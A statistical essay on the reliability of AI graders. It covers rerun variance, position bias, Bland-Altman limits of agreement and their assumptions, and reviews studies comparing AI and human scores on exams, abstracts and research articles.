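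The models disagreed partly because they differed in strictness. GPT-4o Mini gave the lowest faithfulness score on 90% of the items, apparently because it required the source to state a causal link explicitly, while Llama 3.3 70B accepted one that a reader could infer. But the models also ranked the items differently, so adding a constant to the stricter model's scores would remove only some of the disagreement.

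There is less evidence on the effect of prompt wording. For each of ten questions, Yagubyan asked each model which of two answers was better, 20 times with each of two equivalent wordings. The majority verdict changed between wordings in 5 of the 20 combinations of model and question (25%). Yagubyan did not measure how often the majority would change between two batches of 20 with the *same* wording, which would sometimes happen where the votes were nearly even. The 25% therefore probably overstates the effect of wording.

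People who run graders sometimes have to change the model because providers retire old versions. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model on four sets of human-labelled judgements. Moving from one MiniMax release to the next changed accuracy by at most 2.2 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Moving from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size raised accuracy from 46.3% to 61.7% on LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately misleading comparisons. On another set, PandaLM, the largest Qwen3 model was no better than the smallest.

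Two versions of an AI grader can be equally accurate and still give different grades. If each is right on 85% of pass/fail items, they could disagree on as many as 30% of them if they never make a mistake on the same item. A school that switched from one version to the other would see no change in accuracy, but nearly a third of its students could get a different result. To detect this, the school would have to compare the two versions' grades answer by answer.

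### What a deterministic setting does to the error

If a grader's settings make every rerun identical, the rerun variance and the repeatability limit are both zero. Item-specific errors remain, because they were already the same on every run.

Making a grader deterministic can turn rerun error into item-specific error. For example, a grader that samples randomly might give an essay 70 on 60% of runs and 60 on the other 40%, for an expected score of 66. Single runs have a standard deviation of 4.9 points, but if the true score is also 66, the average of many runs is right. If a deterministic setting makes the grader always return its most probable score, it gives this essay 70 every time, an error of +4. On another essay the error might be −4.

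Haldar and Hockenmaier found some support for this in the summary-labelling task. They conclude that switching off random sampling makes the verdicts less accurate, but the loss compared with an average single random run was only 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points, no more than the standard deviation between runs. The better-supported result is that a majority vote over three random runs was 1.4 to 3.0 points more accurate than grading with random sampling switched off.

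Voting also has limits, because much of a grader's error can be item-specific. Yang and colleagues sampled repeated votes from each model on LLMBar and found that the errors in those votes had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models. A correlation of 0.95 means that 95% of the variance in whether a vote is right comes from differences between items. Rerunning the grader can reduce only the other 5%, which comes from differences between votes on the same item. For the smallest Qwen3 model, going from one vote to five raised accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%.

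### Are repeated calls independent?

ISO's definition of precision requires independent results, meaning that no result influences another. The correlation that Yang and colleagues measured does not violate this condition, because votes on one item can be independent and still vary around the same wrong value, just as independent weighings on a badly adjusted scale can all be too high.

Other features of AI graders do threaten independence. A service may store its response to a request and return the stored copy when the request is repeated. If the reruns take place in one conversation, the model's input includes its earlier scores. A fixed seed, when it works, makes the model reuse the same random numbers. In each case, the twelve scores in the worked example might be only four results and eight copies of them, and the analysis of variance would show excellent repeatability that the experimenter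 had created by accident.

Calls sent in a single burst share the same server conditions, so they may agree more closely than calls spread over a day. An experimenter can remove most of the dependence between reruns by switching off stored responses, starting a new conversation for each call and spreading the reruns over time. Whether to fix the seed depends on how the grader will operate. If it will use a fixed seed in practice, the seed is part of the configuration, but identical scores then count as one result, not several.

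### Precise graders with large biases

High precision gives no evidence of trueness, since a grader can repeat a wrong score as reliably as a right one. Zhu and Zhang saw this when they inserted arithmetic slips of known size into solutions and had a model rank each correct solution among nine faulty ones. Over four passes, the model was inconsistent on only 19 of 765 comparisons between a correct and a faulty solution. But when one type of slip produced a large error, the model ranked the correct solution higher in only a third of 36 judgements, which is worse than chance.

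Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, looked for the same pattern on a much larger scale. They tested 21 models from nine providers in March and April 2026, collecting about 541,000 judgements at temperature 0. The models compared pairs of answers from MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences; JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct; and RewardBench, which pairs a chosen answer with a rejected one. The researchers measured agreement with the labels and, in a separate test, had 17 of the models repeat each MT-Bench and JudgeBench comparison three to five times, with stored responses switched off. In a third test, they presented the MT-Bench pairs in both orders to measure position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears.

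Position bias is unusual in that an experimenter can detect it without reference labels. Swapping two answers does not change which is better, so a grader that prefers a different answer after the swap must be wrong at least once. Norman and colleagues measured position bias as the distance between the first answer's win rate and 50%.

Before running the newest models, they predicted that at least one model would have both a test–retest reliability above 0.95 (agreement between reruns, again measured by Krippendorff's alpha) and a position bias above 0.10. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both did. The table compares them with two models that have much less position bias. The first three columns of figures are for MT-Bench, and the last shows agreement beyond chance (kappa) with the correct answers in JudgeBench.

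| Model | Test–retest reliability | Position bias | Verdicts changed by swapping the order | Kappa on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 18.9% | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12.2% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 3.5% | 0.84 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 0.72 |

Someone choosing between Qwen 3 8B and Minimax M2.7 on test–retest reliability alone would pick the worse grader. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of the 17 models, but it had the largest position bias of all 21 and the third-lowest kappa on JudgeBench. Minimax M2.7 was the least repeatable on MT-Bench but agreed with JudgeBench's correct answers far better than Qwen 3 8B did.

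Norman and colleagues call this a "consistency–bias paradox", and suggest in one place that the most reproducible graders are among the least valid. "Paradox" is too strong, because ISO 5725 divides accuracy into trueness and precision, so we should expect some graders to be precise and biased. Repeatability is a poor guide to whether a grader's verdicts are right, but their suggestion about validity does not hold in general. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, was the third most repeatable model and had the second-highest kappa on JudgeBench.

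A position effect is part of the bias when the answers stay in the same order, because the effect is then the same on every rerun. Varying the order between repeats turns it into scatter, which counts as imprecision. Yagubyan's main experiment shuffled the order, and the models departed from their own majority verdict in 13.6% of trials on average. That figure therefore includes position bias as well as repeatability error.

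The study's other main finding was that, on MT-Bench, the models matched 79% to 85% of the human preferences but had kappas of only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but chance alone does not seem to explain it. With three equally common labels (first answer better, second answer better, or a tie), 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. The percentages exclude comparisons that humans called ties, and if the kappas include them, that could account for much of the rest of the gap. Agreement also depended on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench but the second-lowest on JudgeBench.

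Norman and colleagues recommend rerunning a grader at least three times, testing it for position bias and comparing it with labels from at least two benchmarks before deploying it. They recommend an extra check of position bias for graders with a test–retest reliability above 0.95, but less repeatable graders need that check just as much. Swapping the order of the answers changed nearly a fifth of Minimax M2.7's verdicts, even though it had almost no overall preference for either position.

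## How a Bland–Altman analysis works and what it assumes

Rerunning an AI grader shows how much its scores vary, but measuring how far they are from the scores people would give requires a method comparison. Bland and Altman's analysis needs only a mean, a standard deviation and a plot, and they demonstrated it on a data set small enough to check by hand.

### The peak-flow calculation

Peak expiratory flow is the fastest rate at which a person can breathe out, measured in litres per minute (l/min). For their 1986 paper, Bland and Altman compared two meters that measure it, a large Wright meter and a smaller "mini" version, on 17 colleagues and relatives. Each person used both meters twice, but the comparison uses only the first reading from each meter.

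The calculation starts by subtracting the mini meter's reading from the large meter's for each person, and taking the mean of the two. These are five of the 17 pairs:

| Subject | Large meter | Mini meter | Difference | Mean of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 494 | 512 | −18 | 503 |
| 8 | 442 | 380 | +62 | 411 |
| 14 | 478 | 477 | +1 | 477.5 |
| 15 | 178 | 259 | −81 | 218.5 |
| 16 | 423 | 350 | +73 | 386.5 |

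The next step is to plot each difference against the mean of its pair, to see whether the differences change in size or direction as the flow increases. Here they show no obvious pattern, so two numbers can summarise them. The mean difference is −2.1 l/min and the standard deviation is 38.8. Bland and Altman rounded 1.96 up to 2, which gives limits of agreement of

$$-2.1 \pm 2 \times 38.8 = -79.7 \text{ and } +75.5$$

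For about 95% of people, the large meter should therefore read between 80 l/min below the mini meter and 76 l/min above it. In the sample, 16 of the 17 differences fall inside these limits, and the difference for subject 15 falls just outside.

The mean difference alone doesn't show whether the meters are interchangeable. They nearly agree on average, but a doctor needs the right reading for one patient, and a difference of 80 l/min is far too large for that.

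The limits are estimates, and another sample of 17 people would give different ones. Each limit is the mean difference plus or minus $2s$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the differences. The standard error of the mean difference is $s/\sqrt{n}$, or 9.4, and the variance of $s$ is about $s^2/2n$. The variance of a limit is therefore about $s^2/n + 4s^2/2n = 3s^2/n$, which gives a standard error of 16.3. With 17 subjects, a 95% confidence interval extends 2.12 standard errors each way, so the lower limit could plausibly be from −114 to −45, and the upper limit from 41 to 110.

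The last step is to compare the limits with a tolerance. Bland and Altman suggest that a difference of up to 10 l/min would not affect a patient's treatment, while one of 100 l/min would probably rule out the mini meter. Even the most favourable ends of the limits' confidence intervals, −45 and +41 l/min, are well outside a tolerance of 10 l/min, and only 5 of the 17 pairs differed by 10 l/min or less.

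In their second example, which shows the opposite pattern, two ways of measuring oxygen in the blood differed by 0.42 percentage points on average, with a confidence interval of 0.13 to 0.70, so there was clearly some bias. But the limits of agreement were −2.0 to 2.8, which they considered close enough for one method to replace the other. A statistical test of the bias therefore can't show whether two methods agree closely enough to be interchangeable.

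The tolerance has to be set first because almost any limits can look acceptable to someone who has already seen them. Taffé (2022), in *Use of clinical tolerance limits for assessing agreement*, also asks investigators to set it before they see the data, and allows it to vary with the size of the quantity being measured. An exam board might accept a difference of 3 marks near a grade boundary and 6 elsewhere.

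Settling the tolerance early also helps you choose the sample size. Suppose the differences between a grader and its reference labels have a standard deviation of 5 marks. With 50 essays, each limit of agreement is uncertain by about 2.4 marks either way. Reducing that to 1 mark would take about 290 essays.

### Why a high correlation does not show agreement

The two sets of peak-flow readings have a correlation coefficient of 0.94. Before the 1980s, most researchers would have reported that figure as evidence of good agreement.

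Correlation measures how closely the points on a scatter diagram follow a straight line, and it can be perfect for any rising line. Agreement requires the points to follow the line on which the two readings are equal. Altman and Bland point out in *Assessing agreement between methods of measurement* that doubling every measurement from one method would leave the correlation unchanged. A grader that gave every essay exactly half the mark it deserved would therefore have a correlation of 1 with the correct marks.

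Correlation also depends on the range of the sample. Suppose two methods are both unbiased, with independent random errors of standard deviation $\sigma_e$, and the true scores have standard deviation $\sigma_x$. Their correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sigma_x^2}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

If the errors have a standard deviation of 4 marks and the true scores have a standard deviation of 12, the correlation is 0.90. In a class of similar students whose true scores have a standard deviation of only 4, it is 0.50. The limits of agreement are about ±11 marks in both cases. A developer could therefore raise the correlation from 0.50 to 0.90 without improving the grader, by adding some very good and very bad essays to the test.

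The peak-flow data show a milder version of this. The correlation is 0.94 for everyone, but 0.88 among people with a flow below 500 l/min and 0.90 among those above. These lower correlations don't mean that the meters agree less well in each half of the sample than in the whole. The drop is larger in simulated data from *Applying the Right Statistics* (Bland and Altman, 2003), where the correlation falls from 0.86 to about 0.6 in each half.

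Researchers often choose samples that increase the range of measurements, sometimes for good reasons. One study discussed in the 2003 paper compared ultrasound estimates of babies' weights with their birthweights. Its sample included so many small babies that the birthweights had a standard deviation of 1,050 g, against 560 g in an unselected British sample. Including many small babies is a sensible way to test how a method performs on them, but it inflates the correlation.

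It is also hard to know what counts as a high correlation. In one comparison of two methods for estimating newborns' ages, the correlation was 0.85, yet babies assessed at 35 weeks by one method ranged from 34 to 39.5 weeks by the other. In an earlier study of the two peak-flow meters, the correlation was 0.992. When the researchers connected the meters so that both measured the same breath, it rose to 0.996, which they called a "material improvement". A correlation of 0.94 is therefore not obviously good.

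A small p-value adds nothing, because it only shows that the two methods are related, which is almost certain when both are designed to measure the same thing.

Correlation helps answer a different question, whether two methods measure the same underlying quantity. If a benchmark used an AI grader only to rank answers, a constant bias would not change the ranking, and correlation might be more relevant than the limits of agreement. But whether a student reaches a pass mark of 60 depends on the score itself.

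Medicine has mostly accepted the argument. In *Statistical Methods Used to Test for Agreement of Medical Instruments*, Zaki, Bulgiba and colleagues (2012) reviewed 210 studies comparing medical instruments, published between 2007 and 2009. Of these, 85% used limits of agreement and more than a quarter used correlation coefficients. Twenty studies (10%) relied entirely on methods they considered inappropriate, such as correlation or a comparison of means.

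### The assumptions behind the limits

A simple model makes the assumptions easier to see. Let $x$ be the true score of an answer, $y_1$ the AI grader's score and $y_2$ the reference label:

$$y_1 = \alpha + \beta x + e_1 \qquad\qquad y_2 = x + e_2$$

The random errors $e_1$ and $e_2$ have variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$. For a single grading, $e_1$ includes item-specific error as well as rerun error. The grader's bias on an answer worth $x$ is $\alpha + (\beta - 1)x$. If $\beta = 1$, the bias is the same for every answer. Otherwise it varies with $x$, which is called proportional bias. For example, a grader with $\alpha = 7$ and $\beta = 0.75$ overrates an answer worth 25 by 0.75 points and underrates one worth 50 by 5.5.

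The basic analysis assumes that the bias is constant, so $\beta$ must be 1. If $\beta$ isn't 1, the mean difference depends on which essays were in the sample. A grader that adds 6 marks to weak essays and takes 6 from strong ones has a mean difference of zero if the sample contains equal numbers of each, and +3 if three quarters are weak.

The analysis also assumes constant error variances. When errors grow with the score, a single pair of limits of agreement is too wide for low scores and too narrow for high ones.

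The differences should be roughly normal too, because the range within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean covers 95% of values only when the distribution is normal. The scores need not be normal. Subtracting one score from the other removes most of the variation between people or essays and leaves mostly measurement error, which is often close to normal.

Taffé adds the assumption that the two methods have equal error variances. The limits can still contain 95% of the differences without it, because the spread of the differences is constant if the bias and both variances are constant, even when one method is much noisier than the other. Unequal variances cause problems when someone uses the plot to look for proportional bias.

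Bland and Altman proposed two checks, a histogram of the differences and a plot of the differences against the means. In 2003 they wrote of their "chagrin" that few researchers had taken up the histogram and many seemed to think that the plot was the analysis. Researchers who publish the plot without setting a tolerance or interpreting the limits have left out most of the method.

When the checks fail, the limits can often be adapted. If the differences grow in proportion to the score, taking logarithms of the scores first gives limits as ratios. In one example from the 1986 paper, a heart measurement taken from one view was between 0.80 and 1.27 times the measurement from another view in about 95% of cases. Logarithms are less suitable for marks because an essay can score zero, which has no logarithm.

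A more general remedy comes from Bland and Altman (1999), in *Measuring agreement in method comparison studies*, and lets both the bias and the spread change with the score. Bland, in *How do I estimate limits of agreement...*, applies it to 88 pairs of blood glucose readings, one from a finger prick and one from a laboratory. The method has three steps:

1. Fit a straight line to the differences, with the pair mean as the predictor. Here the predicted difference is $1.88 - 0.194 \times \text{mean}$.
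2. Take the distance of each point from that line, ignoring its sign, and fit a second line to those distances. Multiplying the second line by $\sqrt{\pi/2}$, or 1.25, converts an average distance into a standard deviation, which here is $-0.036 + 0.107 \times \text{mean}$.
3. At each value of the mean, add and subtract 1.96 of these standard deviations from the predicted difference.

The simple limits for these data are −2.1 and +2.8 mmol/L at every glucose level. The fitted limits are −0.1 to +1.9 when the mean is 5 mmol/L, and −2.9 to +2.0 when it is 12. The simple limits contain 84 of the 88 differences, close to the intended 95%, but all four exceptions are at the same end of the range. Counting the points inside the limits is therefore a poor test of whether the limits fit the data.

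### Bounded and five-point scales

Scores on a bounded scale cannot fully satisfy these assumptions. If two scores out of 100 have a mean of 95, they can differ by at most 10 (90 and 100). If their mean is 50, they can differ by as much as 100. The possible points on the plot form a diamond that narrows to nothing at both ends of the scale, so the spread of the differences has to shrink there. This matters a great deal when nearly all the answers are good, as they were in Yagubyan's rerun study, but hardly at all when most scores are near the middle.

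Short scales also allow few different results. Two scores on a five-point scale can combine in only 25 ways, so hundreds of answers fall on at most 25 points, and a single dot might represent one answer or eighty. Shifting the dots slightly at random makes the overlap visible, and *Bar Charts Enhance Bland-Altman Plots when Value Ranges are Limited* recommends adding a bar chart to the plot.

The limits also become harder to interpret. *Issues with Bland-Altman plots when the outcome is ordinal* (2025), a statistician's blog post, uses 118 invented pairs of scores on a scale from 0 to 5. The differences were skewed, the 95% limits contained only 89% of them, and taking logarithms did not help.

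*Pitfalls in the statistical examination and interpretation of the correspondence...* compared physicians' and patients' ratings on a five-point scale. For the first item, the limits of agreement were −1.02 and +1.71, and the paper described the upper limit as too wide. But the ratings were in whole points, so the only possible differences between those limits were −1, 0 and +1. Someone who had set a tolerance of one point would have rejected the ratings because the upper limit exceeded it, even though 96.8% of the pairs were within one point of each other.

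For short scales, it is usually clearer to report the share of answers on which the two scores are equal, one point apart, two points apart and so on. The share within the tolerance then measures agreement directly. Taffé develops a version of this for continuous measurements, estimating at each level of the true value the probability that two results differ by less than the tolerance.

### What to plot the differences against

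The usual plot has the mean of the two scores on its horizontal axis. When one method is the reference, its score may seem a more natural choice for that axis, because a teacher wants to know how the grader treats weak and strong essays. Statisticians have disagreed about this for decades. The choice doesn't change the differences, so the mean difference and the simple limits of agreement stay the same. But it can change whether the differences appear to rise or fall with the score, and therefore whether the grader appears to have a proportional bias.

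Bland and Altman (1995), in *Comparing methods of measurement*, argue against plotting the differences against the reference labels. Suppose an essay worth 60 gets 68 from a generous examiner and 60 from an unbiased AI grader. The examiner's error moves the point right, because the label is too high, and down, because the grader's score minus the label is −8. An error in the other direction moves a point left and up. Random errors in the labels therefore create a downward slope, which makes an unbiased grader seem lenient on weak essays and harsh on strong ones.

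If the two sets of scores have equal variances and correlation $\rho$, the expected correlation between the difference and the reference is

$$-\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

With $\rho = 0.8$, this is −0.32, which is easily large enough for someone to notice and explain.

Their real example is 200 pairs of blood pressure readings, taken at the finger by a new method and at the arm by the standard one. The difference, finger minus arm, had a correlation of −0.14 with the arm reading, +0.44 with the finger reading and +0.17 with the mean of the two. All three correlations were statistically significant, so the same data could support a claim that the bias rises or falls as blood pressure increases.

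Fitting a line to predict one method's scores from the other's has the same weakness. In the simulated data from 2003, neither method was biased, but the slope was 0.84 when X predicted Y and 0.89 when Y predicted X. A slope below 1 is therefore not evidence of proportional bias if the predictor contains random error.

The case for plotting differences against the reference, rather than against the mean of the two measurements, is strongest when the reference has almost no error. *Why Bland-Altman plots should use X, not (Y+X)/2...* (Krouwer, 2008), a letter, argues for using the reference. Statistical software now offers both plots, and MedCalc's manual page *Bland-Altman plot* cites Krouwer for the option of using a reference or gold standard as the horizontal axis.

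Taffé, Zuppinger and colleagues (2022) demonstrated the problem by simulation in *The Bland-Altman method should not be used when...*. The true values were spread evenly from 25 to 50. The reference method was almost exact, and the new method had large random errors and the biases from the earlier example, $\alpha = 7$ and $\beta = 0.75$. A line fitted to the usual plot gave estimates of −2.2 for $\alpha$ and 0.99 for $\beta$, which would mean a small constant bias and no proportional bias. Using the reference as the predictor gave 5.4 and 0.79, and both confidence intervals contained the true values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

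The reason is clear from the covariance between the difference $D$ and the pair mean $M$, which determines whether the usual plot has a slope:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(D, M) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\mathrm{Var}(y_1) - \mathrm{Var}(y_2)\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\beta^2 - 1)\,\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_1^2 - \sigma_2^2\right]$$

The usual plot in effect compares two variances, which can differ because of proportional bias or because of a difference in random error. In the simulation, the proportional bias contributes −22.8 to the bracket and the new method's extra random error contributes +23.0, so they cancel almost exactly. This makes Taffé and colleagues' numbers close to a worst case for the usual plot. With less random error in the new method, the plot would have shown at least part of the downward trend. Nobody could have detected the cancellation from the plot alone.

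The same thing may have happened with real data. Taffé and colleagues reanalysed a test of a smartphone app that estimates the calories in a meal from a photograph. The reference values came from a dietician who weighed the food to the gram. In the usual plot, the app appeared almost unbiased. In a plot against the dietician's figures, it appeared to overestimate meals below about 200 kcal and underestimate larger ones.

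Unequal random errors can also create a trend when neither method is biased. *Bias in Bland-Altman but not Regression Validity Analyses* (Hopkins, 2004) gives the example of two unbiased methods whose random errors have standard deviations of 1 and 2, measuring a quantity with a standard deviation of 5. By the formula above, the slope of the usual plot is only about 0.06. Bland and Altman acknowledged this effect in 1995 and added that it would be noticeable only if one method had considerably more error than the other.

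Hopkins's main example is less convincing. It simulates an instrument that its manufacturer has adjusted by regression to predict a reference measurement as closely as possible. The usual plot shows a clear trend. Hopkins calls it an artefact because the instrument's predictions are right on average, in the sense that people for whom it reads 70 have an average reference value of 70. But the average reading for people whose true value is 70 need not be 70, because regression pulls uncertain predictions towards the middle. The instrument therefore reads too high for low true values and too low for high ones. This is a real bias under ISO's definition, which starts from the true value. An AI grader fitted to human labels would have it too.

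Mansournia, Waters and colleagues, including Bland and Altman, replied to both critics in *Bland-Altman methods for comparing methods of measurement and response to criticisms* (2021). They argue that Hopkins applied the method to model validation, for which it was never intended, and ignored measurement error in the predictor. They describe Krouwer's case as narrow and "somewhat unrealistic". It may be rare in clinical medicine, but the dietician's scales and the answer key to an arithmetic test come close to it.

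Neither axis is always right. The table shows the false slope that each plot would have for an AI grader with *no* proportional bias, if the standard deviation were 10 marks for the true scores and 5 marks for the grader's random errors. A slope of −0.20 means that the grader would appear 4 marks harsher on essays at 70 than on essays at 50.

| Standard deviation of errors in the reference | False slope against the reference | False slope against the mean |
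|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.12 |
| 1 | −0.01 | +0.11 |
| 3 | −0.08 | +0.07 |
| 5 | −0.20 | 0 |
| 7 | −0.33 | −0.10 |

When the reference is exact, plotting the differences against the mean produces a false slope, and plotting them against the reference does not. When the reference is as noisy as the grader, the reverse is true. When the reference errors have a standard deviation of 3, the two plots are about equally misleading, and their false slopes point in opposite directions.

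Taffé and colleagues suggest treating the reference as practically free of error if the variance of the true values is at least 100 times the variance of the reference errors (the second row of the table). A reference meets this standard only if two independent sets of equally good labels would correlate at 0.99 or higher. An answer key could meet it, but the average of two or three people's essay marks is very unlikely to.

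With only one score per item from each method, researchers cannot tell which row of the table applies to their study, because they cannot estimate the error variances from single scores. Taffé's methods need repeated measurements from at least one of the two methods, preferably five or more per item. Rerunning the AI grader five times provides these measurements but does not capture item-specific errors, which affect the plot just as much. Collecting several independent human ratings of each answer costs more, but it shows how noisy the reference is, and the choice of axis depends on that noise.

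## What Bland–Altman comparisons of AI and human graders have found

Researchers have run Bland–Altman analyses on AI graders of exam scripts, short answers, conference abstracts and research articles. Some graders gave higher scores than people did and others gave lower ones, and most of the limits of agreement are wide. Unless stated otherwise, differences below are the AI's score minus the human score.

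### Twenty handwritten exams

AlGhamdi (2026), in *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as a grader for a computer graphics exam at a Saudi university. The exam was worth 20 marks, and students wrote by hand in a mix of Arabic and English. AlGhamdi, who teaches the course, marked 20 of the scripts before seeing any AI grades. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, then read the rubric and marked 60 scripts in about 45 minutes.

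The differences in marks, human minus AI, had a mean of −0.68, a standard deviation of 0.68, and limits of agreement from −2.01 to +0.66. The AI's total should usually fall between 2.0 marks above AlGhamdi's and 0.7 marks below it. The paper's discussion section reverses this, putting the AI up to two marks below. The correlation was 0.97.

Limits based on 20 scripts are imprecise. The formula that Bland and Altman used for the peak-flow meters gives each limit a standard error of $\sqrt{3/20} \times 0.68 = 0.26$, and a 95% confidence interval extends 2.09 standard errors, or 0.55 marks, each way. The lower limit could plausibly be from −2.56 to −1.46, and the upper limit from +0.11 to +1.21.

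The paper also reports a t value of −4.18 for the mean difference, which does not match the other figures. The mean and standard deviation give

$$t = \frac{-0.68}{0.68/\sqrt{20}} = -4.47$$

A t value of −4.18 would require a standard deviation of about 0.73, which would give limits of agreement of −2.11 to +0.75. Either t value is strong evidence that the AI was more generous than AlGhamdi, so the difference hardly affects the conclusion.

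A larger problem is that AlGhamdi calculated all these statistics after revising some of the grades. After comparing the human and AI grades, AlGhamdi re-examined 19 grades for questions or parts of questions and changed 18, raising 11 human grades and altering 7 AI grades. In 16 of the 18 cases, the change made the two grades identical. Before these changes, the AI's grades were on average 1.13 marks higher than the human grades. Judging by AlGhamdi's final grades, about a quarter of that gap arose because the human grades were initially too low.

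On 15 other scripts, whose grades AlGhamdi did not change, the AI graded higher than AlGhamdi by an average of 1.18 marks in one session and 1.37 marks a week later. Anyone using this grader on new scripts should therefore expect a bias of more than one mark relative to AlGhamdi, rather than two thirds of a mark.

The true limits are probably wider as well. The two sessions imply a repeatability standard deviation of about 0.7 marks. Rerun error would then account for all of the 0.68, leaving nothing for item-specific errors or inconsistent human marking. With such small samples this could be chance, but it could also result from the revisions.

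### Generous and harsh graders

Jade and Yartsev (2025), in *ChatGPT for Automated Grading of Short Answer Questions in Mechanical Ventilation*, found a large bias in the opposite direction. ChatGPT marked 557 answers by 215 students on a postgraduate medical course, using a 10-point scale. The researchers compared its average scores over five sessions with one human expert's marks. ChatGPT's scores were 1.34 marks lower on average, and it rarely gave full marks. The limits of agreement were −5.21 to +2.52 in the paper's results table. The text gives −3.83 to +2.24, but the midpoint of those limits is −0.80, so they cannot be correct for a mean difference of −1.34.

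Average scores differed little between the five sessions, and Jade and Yartsev describe the variation as minimal, but the scores of individual answers changed a good deal. Even at temperature 0, the residual variance was 1.67, which implies a repeatability standard deviation of 1.3 marks. Averaging five sessions removes most of that variance. For a single grading, the limits of agreement would be about −5.8 to +3.1.

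The model alone may not explain the contrast, because the same model can score higher than human graders on one task and lower on another. In earlier studies that AlGhamdi reviews, ChatGPT-3.5 scored Master's-level answers 3.1 percentage points higher than teachers did, but gave essays for an English-language test much lower scores than the official examiners did.

Gemini 3 Pro shows a similar reversal in two studies from 2026. In *Evaluating large language models for abstract evaluation tasks*, Liu, Sezgin and Youngstrom (2026) had three models score 160 abstracts for a research meeting at a US children's hospital. Two of 14 human reviewers also rated each abstract. Each score was the average of seven criteria rated from 1 to 5. On average, Gemini 3 Pro scored the abstracts 0.42 points higher than the reviewers did and ChatGPT-5 scored them 0.24 points higher, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored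 them 0.02 points lower.

The other study, *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (Alonso-Carracedo, Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues, 2026), used 1,200 short answers from an exam on Linux commands, in which each question was worth between 0.25 and 1.25 marks. Three instructors independently marked every answer. Four models graded the same answers, once with the instructors' rubric and once without it. All eight combinations were harsher on average than the instructors. The mean difference ranged from −0.014 marks per question for Gemini 3 Pro with the rubric to −0.093 for GLM 5 without it.

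The rubric made all four models less harsh. In a medical study that AlGhamdi reviews, a question-specific rubric removed a generous bias of about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. Clear criteria therefore seem to bring both harsh and generous graders closer to human marks, although Claude Code had a detailed rubric and was still generous.

Smaller configuration details, such as batch size, can also affect scores. Liu and colleagues sent each model ten abstracts at a time because, in a pilot, this produced lower scores and better agreement with the reviewers than sending them one at a time. A conference that used the same model and rubric but submitted abstracts individually would probably get more generous scoring than the study did.

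*Using Generative AI to Appraise the Quality of Medical Education Research Studies* (Aldalou, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these comparisons, with 1,423 articles. The models scored each article on a standard 18-point quality checklist. For 97% of the articles, two human reviewers first scored the article independently and then agreed on a score. On average, GPT-5's scores were 0.14 points lower than the human scores, while Claude Sonnet 4's were 0.53 points higher and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were 0.93 points higher.

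GPT-5's total scores differed little from the reviewers' on average, partly because clear biases in two of the six component scores offset each other. All three models tended to score lower than the reviewers on how a study chose its sample, and higher on the evidence that its measurements were valid.

### Limits, tolerances and grade boundaries

The table shows the main results. I estimated the limits for GPT-5 because Aldalou and colleagues present theirs in a plot. GPT-5's scores and the human scores each had a standard deviation of about 2.0. The intraclass correlation (ICC) between them, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the articles, was 0.69, so the standard deviation of the differences should be about $2.0 \times \sqrt{2(1 - 0.69)} = 1.6$.

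| Study | AI grader | Items | Human graders per item | Scale | Mean difference | Limits of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlGhamdi | Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 20 | 1 | 0 to 20 | +0.68 | −0.66 to +2.01 |
| Jade and Yartsev | ChatGPT, average of five sessions | 557 | 1 | 0 to 10 | −1.34 | −5.21 to +2.52 |
| Liu and colleagues | ChatGPT-5 | 160 | 2 | 1 to 5 | +0.24 | −0.99 to +1.47 |
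| Liu and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro | 160 | 2 | 1 to 5 | +0.42 | −0.94 to +1.78 |
| Liu and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 160 | 2 | 1 to 5 | −0.02 | −1.13 to +1.08 |
| Aldalou and colleagues | GPT-5 | 1,423 | Usually 2 | Up to 18 | −0.14 | About −3.2 to +3.0 |
| Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro with rubric | 1,200 | 3 | 0.25 to 1.25 per question | −0.014 | Not given |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 had almost no bias on average, but their scores for individual items could easily be one or three points off. The sample of 1,423 articles gives very precise estimates of the limits of agreement, but the limits are still wide because a larger sample doesn't make individual scores more accurate.

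Although Bland and Altman recommended it, none of these studies set a numerical tolerance in its methods. Jade and Yartsev came closest, adopting in their results a tolerance of ±10% of the scale, or one mark, from earlier work on high-stakes exams. They report that 63% of the answers fell outside it, though the number they give, 342, is 61% of 557. Adopting a tolerance only at the results stage leaves researchers some choice, even if the tolerance was already published. AlGhamdi reports that an earlier study found 70% of ChatGPT-3.5's grades to be within 10% of the teacher's score, so ChatGPT's 37% within tolerance on the ventilation course was poor even for an AI grader.

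Without a tolerance, a study has no fixed criterion for judging whether its limits of agreement are acceptable. Liu and colleagues describe ChatGPT-5's limits as "reasonable overall concordance", although those limits would allow an abstract that the reviewers rated 3 to receive anything from 2.0 to 4.5. *The Assessment of Body Image Based on Large Language Model* labels all eight of its comparisons for the models DeepSeek and Qwen "consistent", including one with limits of −1.59 to +2.38.

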